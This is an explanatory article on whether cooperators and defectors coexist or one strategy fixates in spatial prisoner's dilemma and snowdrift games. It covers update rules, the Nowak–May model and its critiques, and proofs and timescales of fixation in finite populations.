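# Do cooperators and defectors coexist indefinitely in spatial games, or does one strategy eventually take over?

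## What is the spatial prisoner's dilemma, and how can it end?

The spatial prisoner's dilemma is a model from evolutionary game theory, the study of how strategies spread through a population when successful ones are copied more often. Players sit on the points of a grid or network, and each is either a cooperator (C) or a defector (D). A player plays the same two-person game with every neighbour, adds up the earnings, and now and then copies a neighbour's strategy, usually that of a neighbour who earned more. The players have no memory and make no plans. Biologists, economists and physicists have studied the model since the early 1990s, mostly to find out how cooperation can survive where each individual would do better by defecting. Starting from a mixture of C and D, either both strategies persist or one takes over the whole population, which researchers call fixation.

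### The payoffs

When two cooperators meet, each earns a reward R. Two defectors each earn a punishment P. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns the temptation T and the cooperator earns the "sucker's payoff" S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. A player then earns more by defecting, whatever the other player does, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Szabó and Tőke add the common condition 2R > T + S in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, so that two cooperators together earn more than a defector and a cooperator do.

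Most of the literature works with simpler versions that have only one or two free numbers:

| Game | C meets C (R) | C meets D (S) | D meets C (T) | D meets D (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-parameter prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 0 | b | 0 |
| Donation game | b − c | −c | b | 0 |
| Snowdrift game | b − c/2 | b − c | b | 0 |

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the one-parameter version, in which only the temptation b varies, normally between 1 and 2. P and S are equal in this version, so a player who faces a defector loses nothing by cooperating. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, point out that this puts the game exactly on the borderline between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game.

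In the donation game a cooperator pays a cost c to give the other player a benefit b, with b > c, and a defector gives nothing. (The letter b has two meanings in this literature. Next to a cost c it is a benefit, and on its own it is the temptation.)

The snowdrift game is a milder dilemma. Two drivers are stuck at opposite ends of a snowdrift, and both get home if either shovels. Two cooperators split the work, while a lone cooperator does all of it. The payoff order is now T > R > S > P, so the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

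### Without a lattice

The usual benchmark is a well-mixed population, in which everybody is equally likely to meet everybody else. If x is the share of cooperators, the two strategies earn on average

$$\pi_C = Rx + S(1-x), \qquad \pi_D = Tx + P(1-x).$$

The replicator equation makes the share of each strategy grow, per head, at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two strategies it reduces to

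$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)(\pi_C - \pi_D).$$

The sign of the payoff gap therefore determines whether the share of cooperators rises or falls. In the donation game the gap is −c at every x, and the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks exponentially. In the one-parameter game the gap is −(b − 1)x, which approaches zero as cooperators become rare, so they still disappear, but more slowly. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, state the general result that the well-mixed prisoner's dilemma ends in all D from any start that includes some defectors.

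For the snowdrift game the gap is (b − c) − (b − c/2)x. Cooperators earn more than defectors when they are rare and less when they are common, and the two break even at

$$x^* = 1 - \frac{c}{2b-c}.$$

With b = 2 and c = 1 the population settles at two-thirds cooperators, and it returns there after a disturbance.

Textbooks call such a point a mixed equilibrium, which can mislead because in classical game theory "mixed" describes a player who randomises, for instance by cooperating with probability two-thirds. The biologist John Maynard Smith reinterpreted those probabilities as shares of a population, and the spatial literature follows him. Each player is either C or D, and only the population is mixed. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, make the same distinction for animals whose genes allow only pure behaviour, noting that a certain composition of the population is stable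 even though no individual strategy is. A strict prisoner's dilemma has no randomising equilibrium to reinterpret, because defecting is always better. If C and D coexist on a lattice, the cause has to be the arrangement of the players and the way they copy.

Roca and colleagues list the assumptions behind the replicator equation: an infinitely large population, random meetings, no mutation, and growth proportional to payoff differences. A lattice model drops the assumption of random meetings. Simulating it on a computer also drops the assumption of an infinite population, which matters just as much.

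### Who copies whom

Most spatial work uses a square lattice on which each player has either four neighbours (north, east, south and west) or eight (those four plus the diagonals). The edges usually wrap around, so no player is on a boundary. A player's score is its total payoff from all its games. In some models, including Szabó and Tőke's, each player also plays against itself, which earns a cooperator 1 and a defector nothing. With four cooperating neighbours, a cooperator then scores 5 instead of 4, while a defector still scores 4b. Critical values of b from models with and without self-play are therefore not comparable. On an irregular network, players have different numbers of neighbours, so their scores are totals over different numbers of games.

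The update rule is the rule by which a player decides whether to copy a neighbour. Four of them cover most of the research.

Under the deterministic rule "copy the best neighbour", a player compares its score with those of all its neighbours and adopts the strategy of the highest scorer. In *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (Hauert, 2002), players keep their own strategy in a tie.

When players copy in proportion to the payoff difference, each player picks one neighbour at random. If that neighbour earned more, the player copies its strategy with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by a constant large enough to keep the probability at or below 1. Otherwise, the player keeps its current strategy. In a large well-mixed population this rule reproduces the replicator equation, so Roca and colleagues treat it as the fair way to isolate the effect of space.

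The Fermi rule also starts with a random neighbour. Player X, with score $E_X$, copies neighbour Y, with score $E_Y$, with probability

$$W = \frac{1}{1+\exp[-(E_Y-E_X)/K]}.$$

The noise K sets how often a player copies a neighbour who earned less. If the neighbour earned 1 less, the player copies it about once in 22,000 occasions at K = 0.1 and about 12% of the time at K = 0.5. As K grows very large, the likelihood of copying approaches 50%.

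In death-birth updating, a rule from biology, a random player dies and its neighbours compete for the empty site with chances proportional to their fitness. Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues use this rule in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, where fitness is 1 − w + w × payoff. When w is small, payoffs barely affect who wins the site, a case theorists call weak selection. *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* gives the same rule a social interpretation, in which a random individual reconsiders its strategy and chooses among its neighbours' strategies in proportion to fitness.

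Under the Fermi rule and death-birth updating, a player can copy somebody poorer than itself. Under the other two rules it never does.

Models also differ in when players update. With simultaneous updating, everyone plays, and then everyone revises their strategies at once based on the same scores. With one-at-a-time updating, a single random player revises its strategy, and the scores around it change before the next player's turn. In a population of N players, N such turns make one generation, or Monte Carlo step. Szabó and Fáth write that the two schemes produce fundamentally different patterns in space and time. Hauert compared them over a wide range of games, in runs of only 48 generations, and found surprisingly little difference in the average share of cooperators. Both findings can hold, because very different patterns can have similar averages.

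### A defector at the edge of a cluster

Take the one-parameter game with b = 1.5 on a four-neighbour lattice, without self-play. A long straight border separates a block of cooperators from a block of defectors. A defector on the border has one cooperating neighbour and earns 1.5. The cooperator across from it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. Each of them now gets a turn to update:

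| Update rule | Chance that the defector switches to C | Chance that the cooperator switches to D |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best neighbour | 100% | 0% |
| Proportional to payoff difference (constant = 6) | 6.3% | 0% |
| Fermi rule, K = 0.5 | 23.8% | 1.2% |
| Death-birth, w = 0.01 | 25.4% | 24.7% |

The Fermi figure for the defector, for example, is a one-in-four chance of picking the cooperator multiplied by a 95% chance of then copying it. Every rule favours the cooperators here, though by very different margins. Under weak selection the border moves almost at random, with a slight bias toward the cooperators.

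The shape of the border also matters. A single defector in a notch in the cooperators' front line, with three cooperators among its four neighbours, earns 4.5, while those cooperators earn 2, 2 and 3. Under "copy the best neighbour", all three switch to D. Szabó and Tőke write that in Nowak and May's simulations, for some values of b, cooperators advance along straight borders while defectors gain along irregular ones.

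### How a run can end

The simplest endings are all C and all D. Both are absorbing states, meaning the process cannot leave them, because players who can only copy others cannot adopt a strategy that nobody uses.

A run can also end in a frozen mixture, where both strategies remain and no player switches. Hauert found frozen islands of cooperators with purely diagonal borders on the four-neighbour lattice, under "copy the best neighbour" and with T between 1 and 2 (taking R = 1 and P = 0). A cooperator on the border has defector neighbours earning 2T, but it also has an interior cooperator neighbour earning 4, so it keeps cooperating. The defector across the border earns more than any cooperator next to it, so it keeps defecting. Hauert calls these states very fragile because the slightest randomness eliminates the cooperators.

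Another possibility is a repeating cycle. Szabó and Tőke mention small groups of defectors that alternately grow and shrink in Nowak and May's deterministic model with self-play when b is between 5/4 and 4/3. A lone defector among cooperators earns 4b, more than the 5 earned by cooperators farther away, so its four neighbours defect. Each new defector then earns 3b, less than the 4 earned by a cooperator next to it, so all four switch back. The original defector has only defectors around it, so it keeps defecting and the cycle starts again.

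Finally, the mixture may keep fluctuating, with players switching all the time while the overall share of cooperators hovers around a steady average. Szabó and Tőke report this under the Fermi rule for a band of intermediate temptations, with all C below the band and all D above it. (A deterministic rule on a finite lattice can produce irregular fluctuations too. Strictly speaking these are cycles, because N players have only 2^N possible patterns and one of them must eventually recur, but the cycle can be far too long for anyone to observe.)

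*Collaboration drives phase transitions towards cooperation in prisoner's dilemma* (Das Bairagya, Newton and Chakraborty, 2026) presents a model that shows most of these endings. In it, 100 players on a ring play the donation game. A player either chooses its best reply alone or, with probability p, teams up with a neighbour for a joint move that leaves neither worse off and at least one better off. Players do not copy each other. When b is at most 2c and p is below 1, every run ends with every player defecting. When p = 1, runs freeze into mixtures in which no two cooperators are adjacent (b < 2c) or no two defectors are (b > 2c). When b > 2c and p is strictly between 0 and 1, the population fluctuates and never freezes.

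That last result depends on players not copying each other. Two neighbouring defectors in an all-D ring can agree to cooperate, and each then earns b − 2c instead of 0, so cooperation can restart without any existing cooperators, which is impossible under pure imitation.

From Nowak and May onward, simulations in which players only copy one another have produced mixtures of cooperators and defectors that lasted as long as anyone ran the program. But Szabó and Fáth observe that imitation in a finite population can sooner or later reach a uniform state, where evolution stops. If chance can always move every border between cooperators and defectors, a long enough run of luck will eventually eliminate one strategy, so the mixture should be temporary.

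Szabó and Fáth add that the time to reach a uniform state rises very rapidly with population size. Roca and colleagues calculated that even a well-mixed snowdrift population of 100 players spends an extremely long time near the mixture predicted by the replicator equation before one strategy takes over. Some recent papers note in their conclusions that such coexistence is temporary. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025), which models political norm-breaking, describes its stable mixture as coexistence before eventual fixation in a finite population whose members only imitate one another.

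A mixture that holds a steady average for a long time and then ends in fixation is called metastable, and in a simulation it can easily look permanent. Roca and colleagues ran their lattice models for 10,000 generations and averaged over the last 1,000. Over that stretch, a permanent mixture and one that would collapse after a billion generations would both give a flat line.

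## Is the mixture produced by fixed rules and simultaneous updating?

*Evolutionary games and spatial chaos* (Nowak and May, 1992) described the first model to produce lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors. The model had no randomness beyond its starting pattern. Within a year, critics replied that the mixture arose only because all players updated at the same moment. They were right about temptations between 1.8 and 2, the range that had attracted the most attention, but at lower temptations mixtures survive without simultaneous updating.

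### The 1992 model

Players fill a square lattice and play the one-parameter game with their eight neighbours and with themselves. In his 1994 lecture *Necessity and Chance*, May calls self-play reasonable if each "player" is really an organised group holding a territory. All players then update at once, each copying its highest-scoring neighbour unless its own score is the highest.

A cooperator's score is always a whole number, and a defector's score is a whole number times b. The model's behaviour can therefore change only at values of b where a multiple of b begins to exceed a possible cooperator score, such as b = 9/5 and b = 2. There are no such values between these two, so b = 1.81 and b = 1.99 give exactly the same run from the same start.

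### Corners and edges

Picture a large square block of defectors surrounded by cooperators. The defector at a corner of the block has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5b. The cooperators around that corner can see this score, but they can also see cooperators one step further out who have only cooperators around them and earn 9. They switch to D only if the corner defector earns more than that:

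$$5b > 9, \quad \text{so} \quad b > 1.8.$$

Along a straight side of the block, a defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b. The cooperator across from it faces three defectors and earns 6 from its other five neighbours and itself. The defector switches to C if

$$6 > 3b, \quad \text{so} \quad b < 2.$$

Between 1.8 and 2, both conditions hold, and a block of defectors grows at its corners but shrinks along its sides. Cooperators also expand from any block of 2 by 2 or larger. May describes clusters of both kinds that expand, collide and break up, so the pattern never settles.

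Outside this range, the patterns change much less. Below b = 1.8, large blocks of defectors shrink. Above b = 2, cooperators can no longer advance along a straight edge, although Szabó and Fáth note that solid rectangles of cooperators at least three players wide can survive up to b = 3.

The limits depend on whether players also play against themselves. If they don't, the highest-scoring cooperators score 8 instead of 9, and those on a straight edge score 5 instead of 6. Both cooperators and defectors can then grow only when b is between 8/5 and 5/3, a range one third as wide as before. Nowak's *Evolutionary Dynamics* (2006) uses this version and describes results on a 100 by 100 lattice for values of b below, within and above this range. At b = 1.35, a pulsating network of defectors runs through a mostly cooperative population. At b = 1.55, the network is irregular and nearly motionless.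 At b = 1.65, the clusters move constantly and defectors are the majority. At b = 1.70, a few static clusters of cooperators remain among defectors. With four neighbours instead of eight, the clusters move constantly when b is between 4/3 and 3/2.

### Where 0.318 comes from

In the range from 1.8 to 2, the share of cooperators fluctuates around 0.318. May illustrates this with a 300-generation run on a 400 by 400 lattice that starts with 60% cooperators. He reports the same long-run share for almost all starting proportions and arrangements.

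The number has a partial explanation. Suppose a single defector starts in the middle of a very large population of cooperators. After t generations, the area that defectors have reached is a square 2t + 1 players wide. Whenever t is a power of 2, the defectors' territory has straight outer sides. Over the next t generations it expands at the corners and wears away along the sides, until it is square again at 2t. May estimates that i generations into this process, cooperators hold about 4(2i)(2t + 1 − 2i) of the (2t + 1 + 2i)² sites in the square. With s = i/t and t very large, that share becomes 4s(1 − s)/(1 + s)². Averaging it over one doubling, from s = 0 to s = 1, gives

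$$f_C \approx 4\int_0^1 \frac{s(1-s)}{(1+s)^2}\,ds = 12\ln 2 - 8 \approx 0.318.$$

May calls this a crude approximation. It applies to the symmetrical pattern that grows from one defector, and he writes that he and Nowak do not know why it also fits the irregular patterns from random starts. The share also varies between spatial games. Nowak gives about 0.30, rather than 0.318, for the version without self-play.

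The claim that the start hardly matters has held up well within this range. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, varied the initial share of defectors from 10% to 50% at b = 1.83 and found that the long-run state did not change. May writes "almost all" because there are exceptions. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 1 from playing itself, less than the b that each neighbour earns from it, so it disappears in one step. A start that contains only isolated cooperators therefore leads to all D. Outside the range, the final share of cooperators depends heavily on the start.

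The share of cooperators is predictable, but not the position of the clusters. Saif and Gade ran two copies of the same lattice after changing a few players in one of them. Under simultaneous updating, the difference spread until the copies disagreed at a steady fraction of sites.

### What "indefinitely" can mean under a fixed rule

May writes that cooperation and defection persist indefinitely in these patterns. We can state exactly what permanent coexistence would require on a finite lattice with a fixed rule and simultaneous updating.

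There are only 2^N possible patterns, so one must eventually recur. Each pattern determines the next, so the same sequence then repeats, and every run ends in a cycle.

All C and all D are cycles of length one, and so is a frozen mixture. Longer cycles can also contain both strategies, as when a lone defector's neighbours keep switching to D and back. In Nowak's version, the number of defectors alternates between one and nine if b is between 1 and 6/5, and goes from one to nine to five and back to one if b is between 6/5 and 7/5. In both cases C and D coexist forever, even though the population is finite and players only copy one another. Fixation is not inevitable here because no chance event can break the cycle.

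In the constantly changing range, the cycle argument puts no useful limit on how long a run can go before it repeats, because a 99 by 99 lattice has about 10^2950 possible patterns. In a symmetrical example from Nowak, a 69 by 69 lattice starts with a single defector and produces a long series of carpet-like pictures, which he calls a kaleidoscope. The rules preserve the symmetry, so only 630 sites can vary independently, but that still allows about 10^190 patterns. Nowak writes that the run must end in a cycle or a static pattern, and that in the constantly changing range the time before this happens can exceed the lifetime of the universe.

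The cycle argument also does not establish that the final cycle contains both strategies. A run could in principle keep changing for a very long time and then reach all D. On a large lattice this looks very unlikely, because below b = 2 a block of only four cooperators starts to grow again, and all such blocks would have to vanish together. This is a plausibility argument, not a proof, and the simulations only show mixtures lasting for hundreds of generations. The claim that the shifting mixture between b = 1.8 and b = 2 is permanent is an extrapolation from those runs.

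### One player at a time

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance objected to simultaneous updating. They argued that people and organisms mostly act at different, unrelated moments, and that a simulation without a common clock should update at most one player in each small step of time. They left the rest of the model unchanged, including the copying rule.

Huberman and Glance then repeated one of Nowak and May's own experiments, a 99 by 99 lattice of cooperators with a single defector in the centre. With simultaneous updating, they obtained the same symmetrical pattern as Nowak and May, and both strategies were still present after 217 generations. With one player updating at a time, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations. They report that updating one player at a time always led rapidly to universal defection if the lattice started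 with at least one defector.

The scores along a straight edge suggest why timing matters so much. When everybody updates at once, each defector on the edge compares its score of 3b with the 6 scored by the cooperators opposite, and the whole row switches to C together, leaving the border straight. When players update one at a time, one defector on the edge switches first. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, so they score 4b, which is at least 7.2 in this range. The highest score among their cooperating neighbours is 7, so they stay with D. The player that switched scores only 4, so it goes back to D if its next turn comes before anything else nearby changes. An isolated advance by cooperators tends to fail, while defectors at corners still score more than any cooperator. Nowak gives a similar explanation, that randomness disturbs the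 straight borders along which cooperators advance.

Another of Huberman and Glance's experiments fits this explanation. They let players update one at a time but made them act on out-of-date scores. The longer the delay, the more cooperation survived. Simultaneous updating involves the same kind of delay, because each defector in the row responds to scores from before its neighbours switched. Huberman and Glance did not think this result justified the original model, because delayed scores produced complicated behaviour that did not reduce to the simultaneous case.

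### The reply

Nowak and May responded with Sebastian Bonhoeffer in two papers in 1994. In *More Spatial Games*, they compared fixed rules with random ones, discrete time with continuous time, and regular lattices with irregular arrangements of players. Under the main random rule, "probabilistic winning", any neighbour can take over a site, with a probability that depends on its relative score. An adjustable parameter controls how strongly the score counts. In the version Nowak describes in his book, a site becomes C with a probability equal to the cooperators' share of the total payoff in its neighbourhood. According to May's summary of this work, C and D can persist together over a broad range of b under all these changes, although the kaleidoscopes disappear with any departure from strict symmetry or determinism.

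According to Saif and Gade, Nowak and his co-authors found that the two ways of updating give similar results for some values of b but different long-run states when b is between 1.8 and 2. Huberman and Glance had tested the model in the one range where the outcome depends on timing. Their criticism was fair because Nowak and May had emphasised that range, but it did not apply to the whole model.

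Saif and Gade's own simulations support this division. They varied b from 1 to 2 and the fraction of players who update in each step, using a 60 by 60 lattice and 100 different starts for each setting. Whether the outcome was a mixture or all D depended on this fraction only when b was between 1.8 and 2.

In an example from Nowak's book, a block of nine cooperators expands into a population of defectors under one-at-a-time updating, with b = 1.59 and no self-play. Without self-play, defectors begin to gain at corners when b reaches 8/5. Just below that, at 1.59, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7.95, slightly less than the 8 earned by a cooperator with eight cooperating neighbours. The example is therefore outside the disputed range of b and does not contradict Huberman and Glance.

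Random imitation does not eliminate mixtures either. On EvoLudo, his interactive tutorial site, Hauert describes what happens to a straight stripe of cooperators when players copy in proportion to payoff differences. The cooperators expand at first, which makes the border irregular, and defectors then break in. Small compact clusters of cooperators separate and wander among the defectors. Growing clusters often split in two, and shrinking ones usually die out. This example is close to the point where cooperators go extinct. Hauert writes that space still benefits cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma under both ways of updating. Mixtures also survive under the Fermi rule, but only at temptations much closer to 1.

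In their review of the later literature, Roca and colleagues list several papers that found Nowak and May's conclusions robust and others that traced Huberman and Glance's effect to particular payoffs or to players' short memory. In the snowdrift game, updating players one at a time sometimes raises cooperation and sometimes lowers it.

The two sides also disagreed about whether simultaneous updating is realistic. Nowak and his co-authors argued that it is, because many species interact in one season and reproduce in the next. Huberman and Glance accepted that seasons can synchronise reproduction but thought that most social settings have nothing similar. How much this disagreement matters between 1.8 and 2 depends on how close to simultaneous the updating has to be.

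### How much synchrony the mixture needs

Arijit Mukherji, Vijay Rajan and James Slagle tested whether the mixture depends on fixed rules and simultaneous updating in *Nature* in 1996. They changed the 1992 rules in three separate ways, which *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a chapter of a 2024 textbook, lists as exercises. In the first, players occasionally choose C or D at random by mistake. In the second, they occasionally fail to update. In the third, cooperators occasionally cheat by switching to D after updating. The second change tests synchrony most directly, and cooperation disappeared once about 15% of players missed their turn. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in *Robustness of cooperation* (1996).

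Saif and Gade measured the threshold more precisely for b = 1.83. In their model, each player updates with probability p in each step, so p = 1 means that all players update simultaneously and p = 1/N means that one player updates per step on average. On a 60 by 60 lattice, the mixture collapsed at p = 0.8925 and held at p = 0.905. Mixtures on larger lattices survived at slightly lower values of p, and Saif and Gade estimate a limit of 0.868 for an infinite lattice. At that limit, cooperation ends when about 13% of players miss each update, which is close to the figure of Mukherji and colleagues.

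As p falls past a threshold, the share of cooperators drops abruptly from a substantial value to zero. Just below the threshold the mixture is metastable, and the average time before it collapses to all D grows exponentially as p approaches the threshold. Above the threshold, Saif and Gade treat the mixture as stable, which here means stable over their long runs of about 5 million steps.

These results weaken the biological defence. A breeding season that makes most of a population update together might not be enough if one individual in seven updates at a different time.

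Timing is also only one of several details on which the 0.318 mixture depends. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, another chapter of the same textbook, reproduced the mixture on an 81 by 81 lattice with b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start. They then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change to the model at b = 1.85 | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
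| None | about 32% |
| Players choose at random in 4% of updates | about 15% |
| Players choose at random in 5% of updates | about 3% |
| No self-play | none, except small clusters left over from a highly cooperative start |
| One player updates at a time | none |
| Two defectors earn 0.1 each instead of 0 | none, except small clusters left over from a highly cooperative start |

In the row with 5% random choices, nearly all the remaining cooperation comes from those choices, which would produce 2.5% cooperators even without imitation.

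The corner and edge conditions explain two of these results. Without self-play, cooperators advance along edges only if b is below 5/3, so they can't do so at 1.85. When the payoff for mutual defection is 0.1, a defector on a straight edge gets an extra 0.6 from its five defecting neighbors and itself. This raises its total to 6.15, above the 6 of the cooperator opposite, so the cooperators stop advancing.

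May had written that a small positive payoff for mutual defection would not change the findings qualitatively, which seems to conflict with the last row of the table. The same arithmetic may reconcile them. If mutual defection pays P, the corner condition becomes 5b + 4P > 9 and the edge condition becomes 3b + 6P < 6. At P = 0.1, both hold for b between 1.72 and 1.80. This range is lower and narrower than the one at P = 0, and it excludes b = 1.85. By this calculation the range closes at P = 1/6, so May's claim can hold only for smaller values of P.

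Cooperation survives much larger changes to the model when the temptation to defect, b, is lower. Izquierdo and colleagues set b = 1.3 and combined random choices in 5% of updates, no self-play, one-at-a-time updating and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection. Starting from 25%, the long-run share of cooperators was above 50%. Random choices can bring back a strategy that has died out, so this run cannot show whether one strategy would eventually have taken over under pure imitation. But random choices alone would produce only a few per cent of cooperators, so the rest must come from the advantage of clustering.

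Huberman and Glance's result therefore holds for b between 1.8 and 2 in the original version with self-play. Their broader claim, that a single defector is enough to produce all D, is false at lower values of b. At those values, Nowak and May's general claim that local interaction can sustain cooperators without memory or strategy holds under either kind of updating. The kaleidoscopes appear only with a completely fixed rule and exactly simultaneous updating, and the 0.318 mixture appears only when both conditions are at least nearly met.

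If chance decides who updates next, a cycle is also no longer guaranteed, because the same pattern can be followed by different patterns at different times. Some runs still freeze with both strategies present, as Duffy and Janssen found in *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating* (2016). But if the mixture keeps changing, the cycle argument does not rule out a sequence of updates that eliminates one of the strategies.

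## Must a finite population end with one strategy, and how long does that take?

If every player always has some chance of copying any neighbour, a finite population on a connected network eventually becomes all cooperators or all defectors. The proof is short and works for every game, but it gives no useful estimate of how long the two strategies coexist. They can coexist for a few generations or for far longer than anyone could simulate, depending on the game, the network and the number of players.

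### Why one strategy must win

N players occupy a connected network, meaning that a chain of neighbours links any two players. On each turn, a random player picks a random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule, with noise K above zero. Players can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already uses.

1. While both strategies are present, some defector has a cooperator as a neighbour. Otherwise no chain of neighbours could lead from the cooperators to the defectors.
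2. That defector may get the next turn, pick that cooperator and copy it. The Fermi rule gives every such copy a positive probability, even if the cooperator earns much less. If w is the smallest copying probability in the game and k is the largest number of neighbours, the chance of this conversion is at least w/(kN).
3. A mixed population has at most N − 1 defectors, so N − 1 conversions in a row are enough to reach all C. From any mixed pattern, the chance of reaching a uniform state within N − 1 turns is therefore at least p = (w/kN)^(N−1), which is above zero.
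4. The same minimum applies to every later block of N − 1 turns, whatever has happened before. The chance that the mixture survives m blocks is at most (1 − p)^m, which approaches zero as m grows.

The population therefore reaches a uniform state with probability 1. Endless coexistence is conceivable, for instance if one player on a border switched back and forth forever, but all such histories together have probability zero. The same argument works with all D in step 3, so it does not show which strategy wins.

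The proof also gives only a loose upper bound on the time. For 100 players on a four-neighbour lattice with b = 1.5 and K = 0.5, a defector with a payoff of 6 copies a cooperator with a payoff of 0 about six times in a million, which makes p about 10^−774. The upper bound on the expected time is then about 10^776 turns. The real time is far shorter, because a population can become uniform in many ways that are more likely than the one in step 3.

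The network has to be connected because separate pieces could otherwise settle on different strategies. Wang, Yi and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume a connected network in *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks*, and note that without mutation their populations end up as all cooperators or all defectors.

Under the Fermi rule, a finite population eventually ends with one strategy even if everybody updates at once, because there is still a positive chance that one defector switches and nobody else does. Under death-birth updating, simultaneous updates can prevent this. If every player died and a neighbour's offspring took its place at the same moment, each site on a perfect checkerboard of cooperators and defectors would switch strategy at every update, forever.

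### When the proof fails

Step 2 works only if each strategy has a positive probability of being copied across any border between them. The deterministic rules of Nowak and May's model don't meet this condition, so its populations can end in a cycle that contains both strategies.

Randomness alone does not restore the proof, because if players never copy a poorer neighbour, some copies remain impossible and the population can stop changing while both strategies remain. Cooper, Dyer and Mohanaraj (2011), in *On the Imitation Strategy for Games on Graphs*, proved how this happens when players all update at once and copy in proportion to the payoff difference. They set R = 1 and P = 0 and began with players on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours.

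Where a long block of cooperators meets a long block of defectors on a ring, the cooperator at the border earns 1 + S and the defector earns T. If T is greater than 1 + S, the defectors advance, and a large ring with a random start almost certainly ends with only defectors. If T is smaller, it almost certainly ends with only cooperators, with one exception. In both cases, the time this takes grows at most in proportion to the number of players. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, T is above 1 and S is below 0, so T always exceeds 1 + S and a large ring almost certainly ends with only defectors.

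Permanent coexistence on the ring requires an exact tie in payoffs. When T = S + 1, the two players at the border earn the same, so neither copies the other and the ring freezes with both strategies present. In the standard snowdrift game, this happens when b is exactly 1.5c. In the exception mentioned above, T = (S + 1)/2, lone defectors survive between blocks of cooperators, but those payoffs belong to neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the snowdrift game.

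In a well-mixed population, the snowdrift game can freeze for a similar reason. Cooper and colleagues show that with n players the two strategies earn the same when the number of cooperators is

$$\delta^* = \frac{nS-1}{S+T-1}.$$

With b = 2 and c = 1, rescaling the payoffs gives S = 2/3 and T = 4/3, so the balance point is δ* = 2n/3 − 1 cooperators. A population of 99 balances at 65 cooperators and stays there forever. With 100 players, the balance point is 65⅔, which is not a whole number, so the number of cooperators keeps fluctuating until one strategy takes over, after a time exponential in n.

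Even the takeover with 100 players depends on simultaneous updating, which allows many players to switch at once. If they updated one at a time, the number of cooperators would alternate between 65 and 66 forever, since only defectors can switch at 65 and only cooperators can switch at 66. Neither exception occurs under the Fermi rule, because a player sometimes copies a neighbour with an equal or lower payoff.

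The proof also fails if a lost strategy can return. One calculation in *The arrow of evolution when the offspring variance is large* (2022) assumes that a new cooperator appears the instant the last one disappears, and likewise for defectors. The all-C and all-D states are then no longer absorbing, so the population has a long-run distribution of cooperator and defector shares instead of a final state. Mutation has the same effect.

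### How a temporary mixture can look permanent

The matrix M covers every possible pattern of C and D, and its entry M_ij is the probability of moving from pattern i to pattern j in one step. Deleting the rows and columns for all C and all D leaves a smaller matrix, M*, which describes the population while it is still mixed. Some rows of M* add up to less than 1, and the missing amount is the chance of a takeover in the next step from that pattern.

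There is a special distribution μ over the mixed patterns that satisfies

$$\mu M^* = \rho\,\mu,$$

where ρ is the largest eigenvalue of M*. Mathematicians call μ a quasi-stationary distribution. As Faure and Schreiber (2011), in *Quasi-stationary distributions for randomly perturbed dynamical systems*, explain, ρ is the probability that a population starting from μ avoids takeover in the next step. If it does avoid takeover, its distribution is still μ. The chance of surviving t steps is therefore ρ^t, and the expected time until takeover is

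$$1+\rho+\rho^2+\dots = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

Among runs where both strategies survive, the average share of cooperators stays the same over time. If both are still present after a million generations, the expected time until one takes over is the same as it was at the start, so a steady average does not show whether a takeover is near.

An example with three players, all neighbours of one another, shows this. Suppose the player whose strategy differs from the other two always earns 1 more than each of them, as in the snowdrift game with T = 2.5, R = 2.25, S = 1.75 and P = 0. Let q be the Fermi probability of copying someone who earns 1 less. The lone player gets a turn with probability 1/3 and then copies one of the others with probability q, so the chance of a takeover is q/3 per turn. Therefore ρ = 1 − q/3, and the expected time to takeover is 3/q turns, or 1/q generations. The mixture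 lasts about eight generations on average at K = 0.5, but about 22,000 at K = 0.1, even with only three players.

A run that starts from another pattern first takes time to approach μ. The mixture is metastable if this takes much less time than a takeover does. A quasi-stationary distribution can exist without metastability. For example, if payoffs did not matter, a large population would drift towards takeover about as quickly as it approached μ, and there would be no long plateau.

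### Cheng and colleagues' calculations

Cheng, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks*, asked how long the levels of cooperation reported as stable in the literature last. They list Szabó and Tőke's paper on the prisoner's dilemma among many that treated a temporary plateau as the long-run level.

Their players use the Fermi rule, usually with K = 0.1, and start with random strategies. They play on four-neighbour square lattices or on scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. Cheng and colleagues simulated three games:

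- A snowdrift game with T = 1, R = 1 − c/2, S = 1 − c and P = 0.
- A prisoner's dilemma with T = 1, R = c and S = P = 0. Dividing these payoffs by c gives the one-parameter game with b = 1/c (and noise K/c), so a higher c means a lower temptation.
- A voluntary public goods game, in which players pay into a common pool, free-ride on it or stay out for a fixed payoff of 1.

They averaged the time to a uniform state over 100 runs at each value of c. On the lattice, this time rises or falls steeply at certain values of c in all three games. They report the same steep changes on scale-free networks for the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. These changes are clearest in the snowdrift game on the lattice, where they appear even with 25 players. As the population grows, the time becomes extremely long for some values of c.

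Cheng and colleagues call the steep change a phase transition, but they only speculate that a true transition would occur in the limit of infinite size. On a finite lattice with positive noise, the expected time is a smooth function of c.

They also tracked the share of cooperators, which fluctuates widely in a single run. The average over 1,000 runs stays flat for a long time and then slowly moves to a final value. Once every run has ended, that value is the fraction of runs that reached all C. A final average of 0.5 would mean that half the populations had become all cooperators and the other half all defectors.

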